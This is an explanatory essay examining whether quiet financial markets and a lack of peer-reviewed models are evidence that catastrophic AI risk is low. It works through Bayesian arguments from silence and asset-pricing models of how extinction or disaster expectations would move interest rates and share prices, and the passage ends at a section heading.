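# Do quiet markets and missing peer-reviewed studies show that catastrophic AI risk is low?

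## What the two arguments claim and when silence counts as evidence

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes an event that kills a large share of humanity, or does comparable lasting damage, but leaves survivors. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Estimates of both vary enormously, and nobody can check them by letting the event happen. Some economists and commentators have instead looked for indirect evidence in financial markets and the scientific literature. They argue that a looming disaster should move prices, and that two decades of worry should have produced models and peer-reviewed studies. They find neither the price movements nor the research, and conclude that the danger is small, or at least that nobody has made the case for it.

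Both are arguments from silence, which infer that something is absent because the signal it should have produced is absent. Such arguments can be excellent or worthless, depending on how reliably the thing would have produced the signal. For example, a quiet smoke alarm is a good reason to think that the kitchen is not on fire if the alarm works.

### The arguments as Tyler Cowen made them

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made both arguments in 2023. In May of that year he appeared on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind "need to make a more convincing case". In two excerpts transcribed in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*,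 Cowen says that he asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end, and that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where a sceptic can inspect the assumptions of many models and then see how the models fare against data.

That complaint contains two separate demands, one for a model and one for evidence to support it. Anyone can write down assumptions about a hazard that has never occurred, but testing them requires data. One forum member replied that he had built a preliminary model and sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another pointed to a model that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already published, and a third thought any mathematical modelling at this stage would be a pretence of knowledge.

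Cowen's November 2023 column for Bloomberg, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, adds arguments about peer review and market prices. He wrote that the pessimists have no extensive body of peer-reviewed research like the one that supports arguments about climate change. They want to stop a major technology based on very little confirmed research, which he said people might call pseudo-science in another context. He also wrote that market prices don't reflect doom. Risk premiums, the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high, and most economic variables were within their normal ranges.

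The market argument depends heavily on Cowen's answer to an obvious objection, that nobody collects on a bet that the world will end. He argued that there would probably be a period before the end in which a trader could profit by betting on volatility and against the market. Few seasoned traders make that bet. He added that the pessimists he asks almost never say they have adjusted their own portfolios, though this bears on how firmly they hold their belief and hardly at all on what AI will do.

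The strongest version of the market argument starts from the fact that prices pool the judgments of people who lose money when they are wrong. A disaster that took any time to unfold would lower share prices and raise volatility before it was complete, so anyone who foresaw it could profit in the meantime. Competition for that profit would make prices reflect the danger now. They don't, so either the best-paid forecasters in the world have all missed the danger or there is not much danger to see. The research argument also relies on incentives. Scholars make their names by demonstrating large and surprising dangers, and many able people have thought about this one. If the claim is still hard to state precisely after 20 years, that may be because it fails when someone tries to state it.

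Cowen said it was obviously wrong to put the risk at zero. He put AI on a par with supervolcanoes, stray asteroids and nuclear war, and thought it more likely to lower humanity's total existential risk than to raise it. His column therefore supports two separate conclusions, one about the size of the danger and one about whether to halt a technology because of it. Limited research could be a sound objection to a halt even if it is a poor reason to think the danger is small.

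### The arguments in 2025 and 2026

The market argument is still in use. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) proposed a careful, related argument that investors who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save today, so a widely expected AI boom should push up long-term interest rates. The two economists were asking what investors believe about growth. Using those beliefs to judge how dangerous AI is requires the further premise that investors would know.

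Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026 with a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), in which he challenged people worried about AI risk to buy put options, contracts that gain when prices fall far enough. A few weeks later the question became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in public with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%. Most investors seem to have been unconcerned. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He answered "No" and said that the end of civilisation does not come up as a question in his meetings. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors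 are "all over the map", and that some fear the talk of doom could prompt the White House to take a piece of the company and dilute their holdings. Duncan Weldon's column for Clark Center Forum, *AI Risks* (2026), describes what investors worried about instead of catastrophe. They worried first that AI would not work, then early in 2026 that it worked so well it would ruin software firms, and by September that AI shares were overvalued and too concentrated. These accounts are the impressions of a columnist and a few market professionals.

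Softer versions of the research argument circulated in the same month. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* calls the account of how AI would destroy the world "vague". In an interview for The Irish Times's *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that forecasts vary so widely because the forecasters are clueless, and that their numbers therefore contain little information about the world. If Véliz is right, the low numbers are as uninformative as the high ones, though she suspects that the low ones are closer to the truth.

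*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an unsigned Hindustan Times article, restates Cowen's case with some sympathy, then cites the thin evidence base as a reason insurers cannot price AI risks. On that account, the shortage of research helps cause the calm in markets, so the two silences are not fully independent evidence.

### Which event, and by when

People who argue about "AI risk" often mean different events. The Irish Times reported a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and other experts gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century. They put the chance of extinction by then at 0.38%, less than a fifth as high. Nine other forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity, but by 2200.

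The distinction matters to the market argument because a contract can pay out only if somebody is left to pay and somebody to collect. Cowen's intermediate period has survivors, so his test directly measures whether traders expect severe, visible trouble. It applies to extinction only on the assumption that such trouble would come first. Milder dangers already affect prices. According to the Hindustan Times article, fear of AI-enabled hacking helped the share price of the security firm CrowdStrike more than double in six months. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction accept that it poses lesser dangers. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 but wrote that AI carries many real risks.

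The time frame changes the expected signal just as much. If a 10% chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over four years, the annual hazard (the probability that it happens in a given year if it hasn't already) is about 2.6%. Over a decade it is about 1%, and over the rest of the century about 0.14%. Calm prices would be surprising if investors faced the 2.6% hazard, but prices might look much the same as usual if they faced the 0.14% one. An argument that refutes "everyone dies by 2030" can therefore do little to weaken the claim that there is a serious chance of catastrophe this century.

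### How far silence lowers a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact effect of a silence. Let H be the claim that the risk is substantial, on any definition that stays fixed throughout, and let S be the observed silence. In odds form the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

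The left side is the odds on H after the observation. The first term on the right is the odds before it. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the silence if the risk is substantial divided by the probability of the silence if it is not.

Suppose a person is 10% confident that the risk is substantial, which is different from putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Suppose also that silence is 95% likely if the risk is not substantial, leaving a 5% chance of a false alarm. If silence is also 80% likely when the risk is substantial, because the signal is hard to produce or spot, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Silence then lowers the odds from 1 to 9 (0.111) to 0.094, and the person's confidence from 10% to 8.6%. If a substantial risk would almost always have set off a signal, so that silence is only 10% likely, the ratio is about 0.11 and the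 person's confidence falls to 1.2%.

| Chance of silence if the risk is substantial | Likelihood ratio | Probability after silence | Probability had a signal appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.2% | 66.7% |

The same quiet market or lack of peer-reviewed studies can thus be slight evidence against the danger or come close to refuting it, depending only on the value in the first column. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the danger afterwards. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 46% in the 80% case and at 9.5% in the 10% case.

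People on both sides of the AI dispute accept this rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading example of a pessimist in Cowen's column, once defended the principle that failing to see expected evidence for a claim must lower the claim's probability, if only slightly. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has challenged such pessimists to bet on their views, quoted the passage with delight in *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false whenever seeing the evidence would have raised the probability, though the absence is often very weak evidence.

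The philosopher Elliott Sober cautions that what a failed search shows can depend on how fully we describe its results. For example, if finding a fossil intermediate between two species favours the view that they share an ancestor, then not finding one must count against it. But a palaeontologist who has dug up other fossils, none of them intermediate, knows more than "no intermediate found", and the fuller description need not favour separate ancestry. Sober appeals to the principle of total evidence, which requires using the strongest description available. "No doom in the price" is a similarly weak description. Investors have set particular yields and share prices, which could fit a harmless boom, a dangerous boom, or neither. Several people who worry about AI safety would not even predict a falling market. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in his newsletter Slow Boring that the investment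 advice he has had from them is mostly bullish.

### What makes a silence informative

This problem has long been familiar in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) criticizes doctors for calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments, as though it had shown that no difference exists. Its strongest example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the clinically worthwhile difference if it existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their results were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

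A null result in that trial was 95% likely if there was a worthwhile difference. It was also about 95% likely if there was no difference at all, because of the usual significance threshold. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as in the top row of the table, and the null result should not have changed a reader's beliefs.

Many inconclusive results together can also be weak evidence that an effect is absent. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five reached statistical significance. Pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but the lack of significance in most of them had long delayed recognition that the treatment worked. Altman and Bland recommend asking how large an effect the data leave open. In a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), they objected to a paper that called removing children's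 adenoids ineffective against ear infections when its data were compatible with an 18-percentage-point reduction in risk. The equivalent question for markets is what size of AI risk, over what period, today's prices would rule out.

The 1995 note also separates belief from action. Altman and Bland wrote that it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. But they doubted that missing evidence is a good enough reason to do nothing about public health risks such as pesticide residues in drinking water or the possible spread of bovine spongiform encephalopathy ("mad cow disease") from cattle. Cowen's demand for confirmed research treats a halt to AI like a new treatment, which needs evidence before it is adopted. His opponents treat AI like pesticide residue, a possible hazard for which missing evidence may not justify inaction. Bayes' rule can't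 settle this disagreement because it gives a probability but doesn't determine what to do.

An argument from silence can be reasonable, as in "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects". "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has much the same form, but textbooks use arguments like it to illustrate a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) attributes the difference to content, specifically the prior probability of the claim and the sensitivity of the test, meaning how often the test gives a positive result when there is something to find. The argument about ghosts is weak because ghosts are improbable to begin with and nobody has an instrument that would detect them.

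Sensitivity also explains why silence and a signal move the probability by such different amounts in some rows of the table. In the 80% case, the test detects a substantial risk only one time in five but raises a false alarm only one time in twenty. Silence then lowers the probability by about 1.5 percentage points, while a signal would have tripled it. A person can therefore consistently regard a market panic over AI as alarming and the lack of one as barely reassuring.

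*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) adds the idea of epistemic closure, the degree to which a source would include a fact if it were true. A railway timetable that does not list Hatfield is excellent evidence that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. An office picnic organiser's report that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming" tells you little if nobody has replied yet, but a great deal if everybody else has. When 72 students rated arguments based on a library catalogue, a timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive, their ratings of negative evidence varied with the source. This shows how people judge such evidence, while the claim about how they should judge it rests on probability theory. In the dispute over AI, Cowen treats market prices roughly like the timetable, as a source that would show the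 risk if it were there, while his critics think they are more like the picnic replies when few people have answered.

Cowen gave his best reason for preferring the timetable in August 2026, in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, another post on Marginal Revolution. One reply to him holds that no signal will come in time, because AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time people start to worry about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that the person who makes this reply is already worried. If public evidence convinced that person, further evidence should convince traders too. If the takeover will be too sudden and furtive to leave evidence, that person should not be able to see it coming either. Cowen allowed that the position is not strictly self-contradictory, but he called it absurd.

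This answer is strong against anyone who is confident of disaster and expects trouble to mount in public. It is weaker against someone who puts the chance at one in ten on general grounds. That person does not claim to foresee anything others cannot, and a trader could agree with the estimate without finding a trade worth making. The answer also concerns what traders will learn as problems multiply. Until then, calm prices are evidence only of whether traders already expect those problems.

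### Three questions for each silence

The number in the first column of the table is easier to estimate in parts. If the risk were substantial, a signal would appear only if three conditions held: there was something for a trader to trade on or a researcher to measure, an outsider could see it, and someone would gain by producing the signal. The chances of these conditions multiply, so silence is strong evidence only if all three are very likely. If each has a 60% chance, conditional on the others, a signal appears only 22% of the time. Silence is then 78% likely, which leaves the sceptic near the 8.6% result. To reach the 1.2% result, each chance has to be about 97%.

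The ratios for different silences can also be multiplied if the silences are independent. If calm prices and missing studies were independent, each with the ratio of 0.84, together they would lower the probability from 10% to 7.3%. But if prices are calm only because traders have no studies to read, the calm prices add no evidence beyond the missing studies.

It is most doubtful that a high risk would produce the expected evidence when the risk is extinction. The Hindustan Times article points out that even people who correctly calculate the chance of extinction have little reason to buy insurance against it, because the seller would not be around to pay. The doubt is smaller, and Cowen's argument stronger, for a catastrophe with survivors or a long and frightening approach to extinction. On the research side, an explicit model could exist today, but a test against outcomes can only use events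 short of the disaster.

*The epistemology of absence-based inference* sets out a coverage condition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, under which silence is reliable only if the source would have reported the news had there been any. Fear of disaster and hope of enormous profits can both affect a share price, in opposite directions, but an outsider sees only one number. Research may exist but go unseen if a company keeps it internal or its authors publish somewhere the searcher does not look.

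Producing a signal has a cost, so someone must stand to gain from it. A trader who spots an overpriced share can profit when the price falls, but it is less clear how a trader would profit from foreseeing the end of the world. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that talk of existential danger is, if anything, good for AI companies, because firms and governments would then have to buy AI to defend themselves. An investor who took the warnings seriously and agreed with Singh would buy AI shares, which would help push up the prices that others read as a sign of calm.

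## What asset prices should look like if investors expected a catastrophe

The most developed version of the market argument concerns interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, study transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider two cases, one in which AI makes world output grow by more than 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. They argue that investors who expected either would push up the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The rate should therefore rise even if investors disagree about which of the two to expect.

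### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

The argument starts from consumption smoothing. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich, so they prefer to spread their spending fairly evenly over their lives. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years will want to spend some of that wealth now by saving less or borrowing more. If most people do this, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect humanity to be extinct in ten years also have less reason to save, because nobody will be around to spend the savings.

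To put this in mathematical terms, consider a household that gives up one unit of consumption this year to lend it out until next year. Let $u'(C)$ be marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit when consumption is $C$. Let $\beta$ be the weight the household puts on next year relative to this year, $s$ the probability that it survives until then, and $r$ the real interest rate. The household is content with its level of saving when:

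$$u'(C_t) = \beta \, s \, (1+r) \, E[u'(C_{t+1})]$$

The left side is what the household loses by lending, and the right side is what it expects to gain, averaged over the futures in which it survives. If the chance of survival $s$ falls, $r$ must rise to keep the two sides equal. If the household expects to consume more next year, its marginal utility next year is lower, so $r$ must also rise.

With a standard form of utility and a growth rate that everyone knows in advance, this condition reduces to the Ramsey rule:

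$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and the discount rate $\rho$ combines ordinary impatience with the annual chance of death. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, $\sigma$, measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year in return for interest. When $\sigma$ is low, people strongly prefer steady spending, so if they expect to be richer later, they will save only at a high interest rate.

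For a rough calculation, Chow and his co-authors set $\sigma$ to 1 and $\rho$ to 1%. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real interest rate of 2%, which they judge close to the level in advanced economies. Growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

The exact interest rate depends heavily on $\sigma$, which economists usually set between about 0.2 and 2. Growth of 30% implies a rate of 151% at the bottom of that range and 16% at the top. When Chow and colleagues compared countries' real interest rates with forecasts of their growth, their average estimate of $1/\sigma$ was 0.53, which would put the rate at about 17%, still too high to overlook. They were extrapolating from changes in growth many times smaller than the one they were interested in, and growth forecasts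 explained little of the variation in rates.

A larger problem for the growth half of the argument is that getting richer might not make an extra dollar less valuable to people. If AI brings new goods that people want as much as anything they want today, marginal utility could stay high however much they consume. It could also stay high if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, since a boom that lifts everybody equally would leave them feeling no richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a related doubt, that "economic growth" is not one thing. In the forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one contributor judged that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. On that view, low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect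 a boom soon, though nobody can infer their exact beliefs from rates.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate, because people save as a precaution against the bad outcomes. For growth that follows a bell curve with variance $Var$, the rule becomes:

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma} - \frac{Var}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is one third and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by 4.5 points, which cancels the effect of an extra 1.5 points of expected growth.

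Extinction risk would still raise interest rates despite these complications, because people have no use for savings after extinction, whatever they think of new goods or of their neighbours. There is little direct evidence of this effect, because nobody has measured extinction risk over time to compare it with interest rates. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS therapy became available in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

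These results fit the theory, but education is a poor stand-in for saving because people can leave money to their children but not a degree. Extinction would kill the children too, so expecting it could discourage saving more than expecting one's own death does. Surveys of saving and the fear of nuclear war are more relevant, although many people would survive most nuclear wars.

### How large a risk would show in bond yields

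The Ramsey rule makes it easy to convert a probability of extinction into an interest rate. Suppose that the annual hazard $h$ is constant and that the chance of extinction within $T$ years is $P$. The chance of surviving all $T$ years is then $1-P = e^{-hT}$, so:

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}$$

The hazard is part of $\rho$, so it adds directly to the real interest rate, point for point.

| Chance of extinction | Period | Percentage points added to the real rate |
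|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 6.9 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.1 |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35 |
| 1% | 30 years | 0.03 |

According to Chow and colleagues, the US 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. A general belief in a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the rate by four times as much, an increase that monetary policy could not plausibly hide. Low yields are therefore strong evidence that investors as a whole did not hold that belief.

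It is harder to rule out that investors believe in the 10% chance over ten years, which is roughly the estimate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026. That belief would add about one percentage point to the real interest rate. To detect the addition, economists would have to know to within a point what the rate would have been without it, and they don't. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, estimates that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural real rate in advanced economies by about 5 points over half a century. An extinction premium of one point could have appeared during that decline without anyone being able to identify it. The premiums in the last two rows of the table are smaller than the disagreements between economists about where rates would normally be, so bond yields would look unremarkable even if every investor held either belief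 with complete conviction.

The table assumes that the bond matures at the end of the dangerous period. A longer bond spreads the effect over more years. If investors expected a 50% chance of extinction in the next ten years and none afterwards, the 30-year real rate would rise by only 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance confined to the next ten years would raise it by 0.35 points, the same as a 10% chance spread over all 30. Thirty-year yields are therefore a poor test of claims about the next decade, and yields on bonds that mature in ten years are a better one.

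Asset prices also depend on how widely investors share the belief. Chow and colleagues describe prices as, very roughly, a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Suppose that people with a tenth of all wealth put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50% and everyone else puts it at zero. The average is 5%, which adds about half a percentage point to the ten-year interest rate, so a minority could be terrified without moving prices much.

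The 31% figure also shrinks once investors are unsure that the boom will come. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will make them so rich that an extra dollar is worthless to them. A bond that pays out in 30 years keeps at least 90% of its value, because its payout is worth as much as before in the other 90% of futures. Its yield can therefore rise by at most 0.35 percentage points, the same as for a 10% chance of extinction over that period. Chow and colleagues point out that their calculation assumes certainty about growth. Without that assumption, interest rates can much more easily rule out that investors are confident of imminent transformation than that they seriously suspect it.

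People also might not act on a moderate risk at all. Consider a household with $\sigma$ equal to 1, forty years of spending ahead of it and an interest rate of zero. It learns that the world has a 10% chance of ending in exactly ten years. Its best plan is to spend about 8% more than it had intended for the first ten years and, if the world survives, about 3% less for the next thirty. But this change is worth only as much as a permanent 0.1% rise in spending, so a household could easily believe in the danger and still not change its budget. If the chance is 50%, its best plan is to spend 60% more at first and 20% less later. The gain is then equivalent to a 5.6% rise in spending, so the household would be more likely to act.

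Chow and colleagues reply that short-sighted consumers don't matter as long as traders in financial markets look ahead. This is convincing for growth, because a trader who correctly predicts a boom will be alive to collect the profit. But a trader who expects extinction and doesn't want to spend more now can profit only if other investors reach the same view and push bond prices down while there is still time to spend the money.

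### Why relative prices do not reveal extinction risk

The argument so far has used the level of interest rates. Most discussions of market fear are instead about one price relative to another, such as the extra return on shares over government bonds. Extinction risk has no effect on many of these comparisons.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain why, using the stochastic discount factor. This is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. It is high for states in which people are poor and an extra unit would help them a great deal, and low for states in which they are rich. If an asset pays $Y$ on some future date and $M$ is the discount factor for that date, the asset's price today is the average of the two multiplied together:

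$$V(Y) = E[M\,Y]$$

If humanity is extinct on that date, $M$ is zero because nobody is left to value the payment. The price therefore equals the probability of survival multiplied by the average of $MY$ in the futures where humanity survives. The probability of survival is the same for any two assets that pay on the same date, so it cancels when one price is divided by the other.

Suppose a safe bond costs $80 and a riskier claim that pays on the same day costs $40. Investors then come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction before that day, and nothing else changes. The bond falls to $72 and the riskier claim to $36. Both are 10% cheaper, but the bond still costs twice as much as the riskier claim, so an analyst who watched only the ratio of the two prices would see no change.

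Risk premiums should look ordinary whether the chance of extinction is zero or large, which weakens one of the observations in Cowen's Bloomberg column, that they were not especially high. Investors demand a premium because risky assets do worse than safe ones when things go badly. But Chow and colleagues note that extinction would set the return on shares and bonds alike to minus 100%, so it cannot help explain why shares normally earn more. Risk premiums are informative only if investors expect a period of visible trouble first, as Cowen does.

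The cancellation is exact only for payments on the same date. A constant hazard lowers the price of a bond maturing in 30 years more than that of one maturing in two, so the level of yields can still carry a signal. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that $M$ would also be zero in a world so abundant that everyone could consume without limit, so a rise in yields would not show whether investors feared extinction or expected such abundance.

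Share prices are more ambiguous still. A share is a claim on a stream of future dividends, so faster growth affects it in two ways. The dividends get larger, but the interest rate used to discount them also rises. In the simplest case, with steady growth and no uncertainty, the price of a share as a multiple of its annual dividend is:

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g} = \frac{1}{\rho + g\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-1\right)}$$

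If $\sigma$ is below 1, faster growth raises the interest rate by more than it raises dividend growth, so share prices fall. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they rise. Chow and colleagues reverse this condition in one passage, but their formula and their example of a study that estimated $\sigma$ at 0.1 both imply the version given here. They report that papers on the wider economy often set $\sigma$ below 1 while papers on asset prices typically set it above 1, so economists disagree even on the direction of the effect.

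With $\rho$ at 3% and $\sigma$ at 0.5, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% cuts the price of a share from 20 times its dividend to about 17. A 1% annual chance of extinction, with growth unchanged, also cuts it to about 17. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, the same rise in growth increases the price from 43 times the dividend to 50. A stock market that hardly moves could therefore mean that investors have no expectations about AI, or that their hopes of faster growth and fears of extinction have roughly offsetting effects on prices.

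The share prices of individual AI companies are no easier to interpret. The shares can be valuable only in futures where AI doesn't kill everyone, so a high price mostly reflects what investors expect in those futures. Even then, a government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, or the company that built it might be private, so the public couldn't buy its shares.

### Disasters that leave survivors lower safe rates

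Expecting a catastrophe that leaves survivors should push safe interest rates down, whereas expecting extinction should push them up. The survivable kind is much closer to what economists usually mean by disaster risk. Thomas Rietz and Robert Barro used the possibility of rare economic disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. In their disasters, consumption collapses, but people are still alive and safe assets still pay. A dollar is worth more than usual to someone who has just become poor, so investors will pay a high price today for a bond that delivers one, and a high price means a low yield.

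The same discount factor gives the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the annual chance of the disaster, $b$ the fraction by which survivors' consumption falls, and $\gamma$ investors' risk aversion, which equals $1/\sigma$ in this simple model. Let $q$ be the chance that, if the disaster happens, a bond's owner survives and the bond pays in full. The change in the safe real rate is approximately:

$$\Delta r \approx p\left[1 - q\,(1-b)^{-\gamma}\right]$$

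For extinction, $q$ is zero, so the rate rises by $p$, as before. If $\gamma$ is 3 and consumption falls by 40%, survivors value an extra dollar about 4.6 times as much as they did before the disaster. A 1% annual chance of such a disaster lowers the safe rate by about 3.6 percentage points if every owner survives and every bond pays.

| Event with a 1% annual chance | $q$ | Change in the safe real rate |
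|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | +1.0 points |
| 40% fall in consumption, every owner survives | 1 | −3.6 points |
| 40% fall, half of bond owners die | 0.5 | −1.3 points |
| 40% fall, four in five bond owners die | 0.2 | +0.1 points |

All four rows describe terrible events, and the last two kill a large enough share of humanity to count as catastrophes under the definition used here. But the safe rate can rise, fall or barely move, depending on how many bond owners would survive and how poor they would be. In this example, these two effects cancel out when $q$ is about 22%. If the government would default during the event, that lowers $q$ in the same way as deaths among its creditors.

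Investors who fear AI might well fear several of these events at once, and the effects on the safe rate can then offset each other. With the same risk aversion, a 1% annual chance of extinction and a 0.28% annual chance of the 40% collapse would together leave the safe rate unchanged, even though they amount to roughly a one in eight chance of one disaster or the other over ten years.

Changes in yields are ambiguous for the same reason as their level. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the release of new AI models, but this may mean that investors became less worried about extinction or more worried about a disaster they would survive.

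Risk premiums are more useful for judging whether investors expected a survivable disaster than whether they expected extinction. In the 40% collapse, shares lose much of their value while safe bonds keep paying, so investors demand a higher return to hold shares. In the simplest version of the model, where dividends fall as far as consumption, the 1% annual chance of collapse adds about 1.4 percentage points to the gap between the expected returns on shares and safe bonds. Cowen's observation that risk premiums looked ordinary is therefore reasonable evidence that investors did not expect a survivable disaster on this scale. Its main limitation is that expected returns on shares are hard to measure because nobody observes them directly.

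### Two models of the same technology with opposite results

Economists have not settled whether investors who expect transformative AI would push interest rates up or down, even if those investors expect no disaster. The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that give both answers.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) starts from the growth case in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, leaves out extinction, and adds competition between households to own capital. In the model, transformative AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that control depends on how much capital it owns that day. Before then, capital therefore offers both its usual return and a claim on future AI labour. A bond offers no such claim, so it must pay much more interest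 to compete.

If control of the AI is proportional to wealth, the one-year real rate starts at 9.85% when households believe a timeline based on the forecasts of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and at 16.34% when they believe one from the forecasting site Metaculus. If wealth doesn't affect who controls the AI, the one-year rate stays at about 3% on either timeline, even though households expect growth to reach 30% a year once the technology arrives. Only longer-term rates rise much, with 30-year rates of 7.2% and 5.7%. Most of the jump in short-term rates therefore comes from the assumed race for control of the AI. Maresca concedes that the saving behind it is extreme, with households initially saving around 80% of the economy's output. The race is also futile, because the households are all identical and none gets ahead.

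Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reproduces the abstract of a later model in which Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe rate falls to near zero. The results differ mainly because of who can own which assets. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the later model, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people whose saving sets the safe rate may miss those gains and see their wages lose value, so they expect to become poorer during the boom. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, a newsletter article from July 2026, quotes Maresca's explanation that workers without access to risky markets save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", which pushes the safe rate down.

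Chow and colleagues considered inequality and expected it only to dampen the rise in rates, because they thought the newly rich would have the most influence on prices. Maresca's second model shows how that expectation can fail if the rich put their money in shares and leave safe bonds to everyone else. Neither extreme is realistic. Contrary to the first model, many people own almost no capital. The second model divides investors too sharply, since pension funds and wealthy households hold bonds as well as shares. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and that range runs from about zero to 16%.

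Normal interest rates fall inside that range, so they cannot show by themselves that investors expect nothing unusual from AI. But the second model also predicts that the premium investors demand for holding shares would grow from 6% to more than 20%. Calm markets could contradict that prediction, because a change that large would be hard to miss even with crude measurements.

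## What bond yields and share prices have done as AI advanced

Real interest rates have risen since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but they remain far below the levels theory predicts if investors are sure of explosive growth or imminent extinction. The most direct measure is the yield on TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. At the end of 2022, the ten-year and 30-year yields were both about 1.6%. In April 2026, the 30-year yield averaged 2.66%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and the asset manager State Street put the ten-year yield at roughly 1.9%.

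Most of the rise is in the rate investors demand for lending far into the future. Together, the two yields imply a real rate of about 3% for the twenty years starting in 2036. The equivalent rate at the end of 2022 was about 1.6%. Fear of extinction within the next decade should raise the ten-year yield, but that has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points.

If a growing fear of extinction were the only thing that had changed since 2022, the rise in yields would be consistent with an added chance of extinction of about 3% within ten years and 27% within 30. Many other things have changed too, so these figures are not estimates of what investors believe. But they show that yields most people would call ordinary are consistent with substantial fear about the more distant future.

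### Why real rates have risen since 2022

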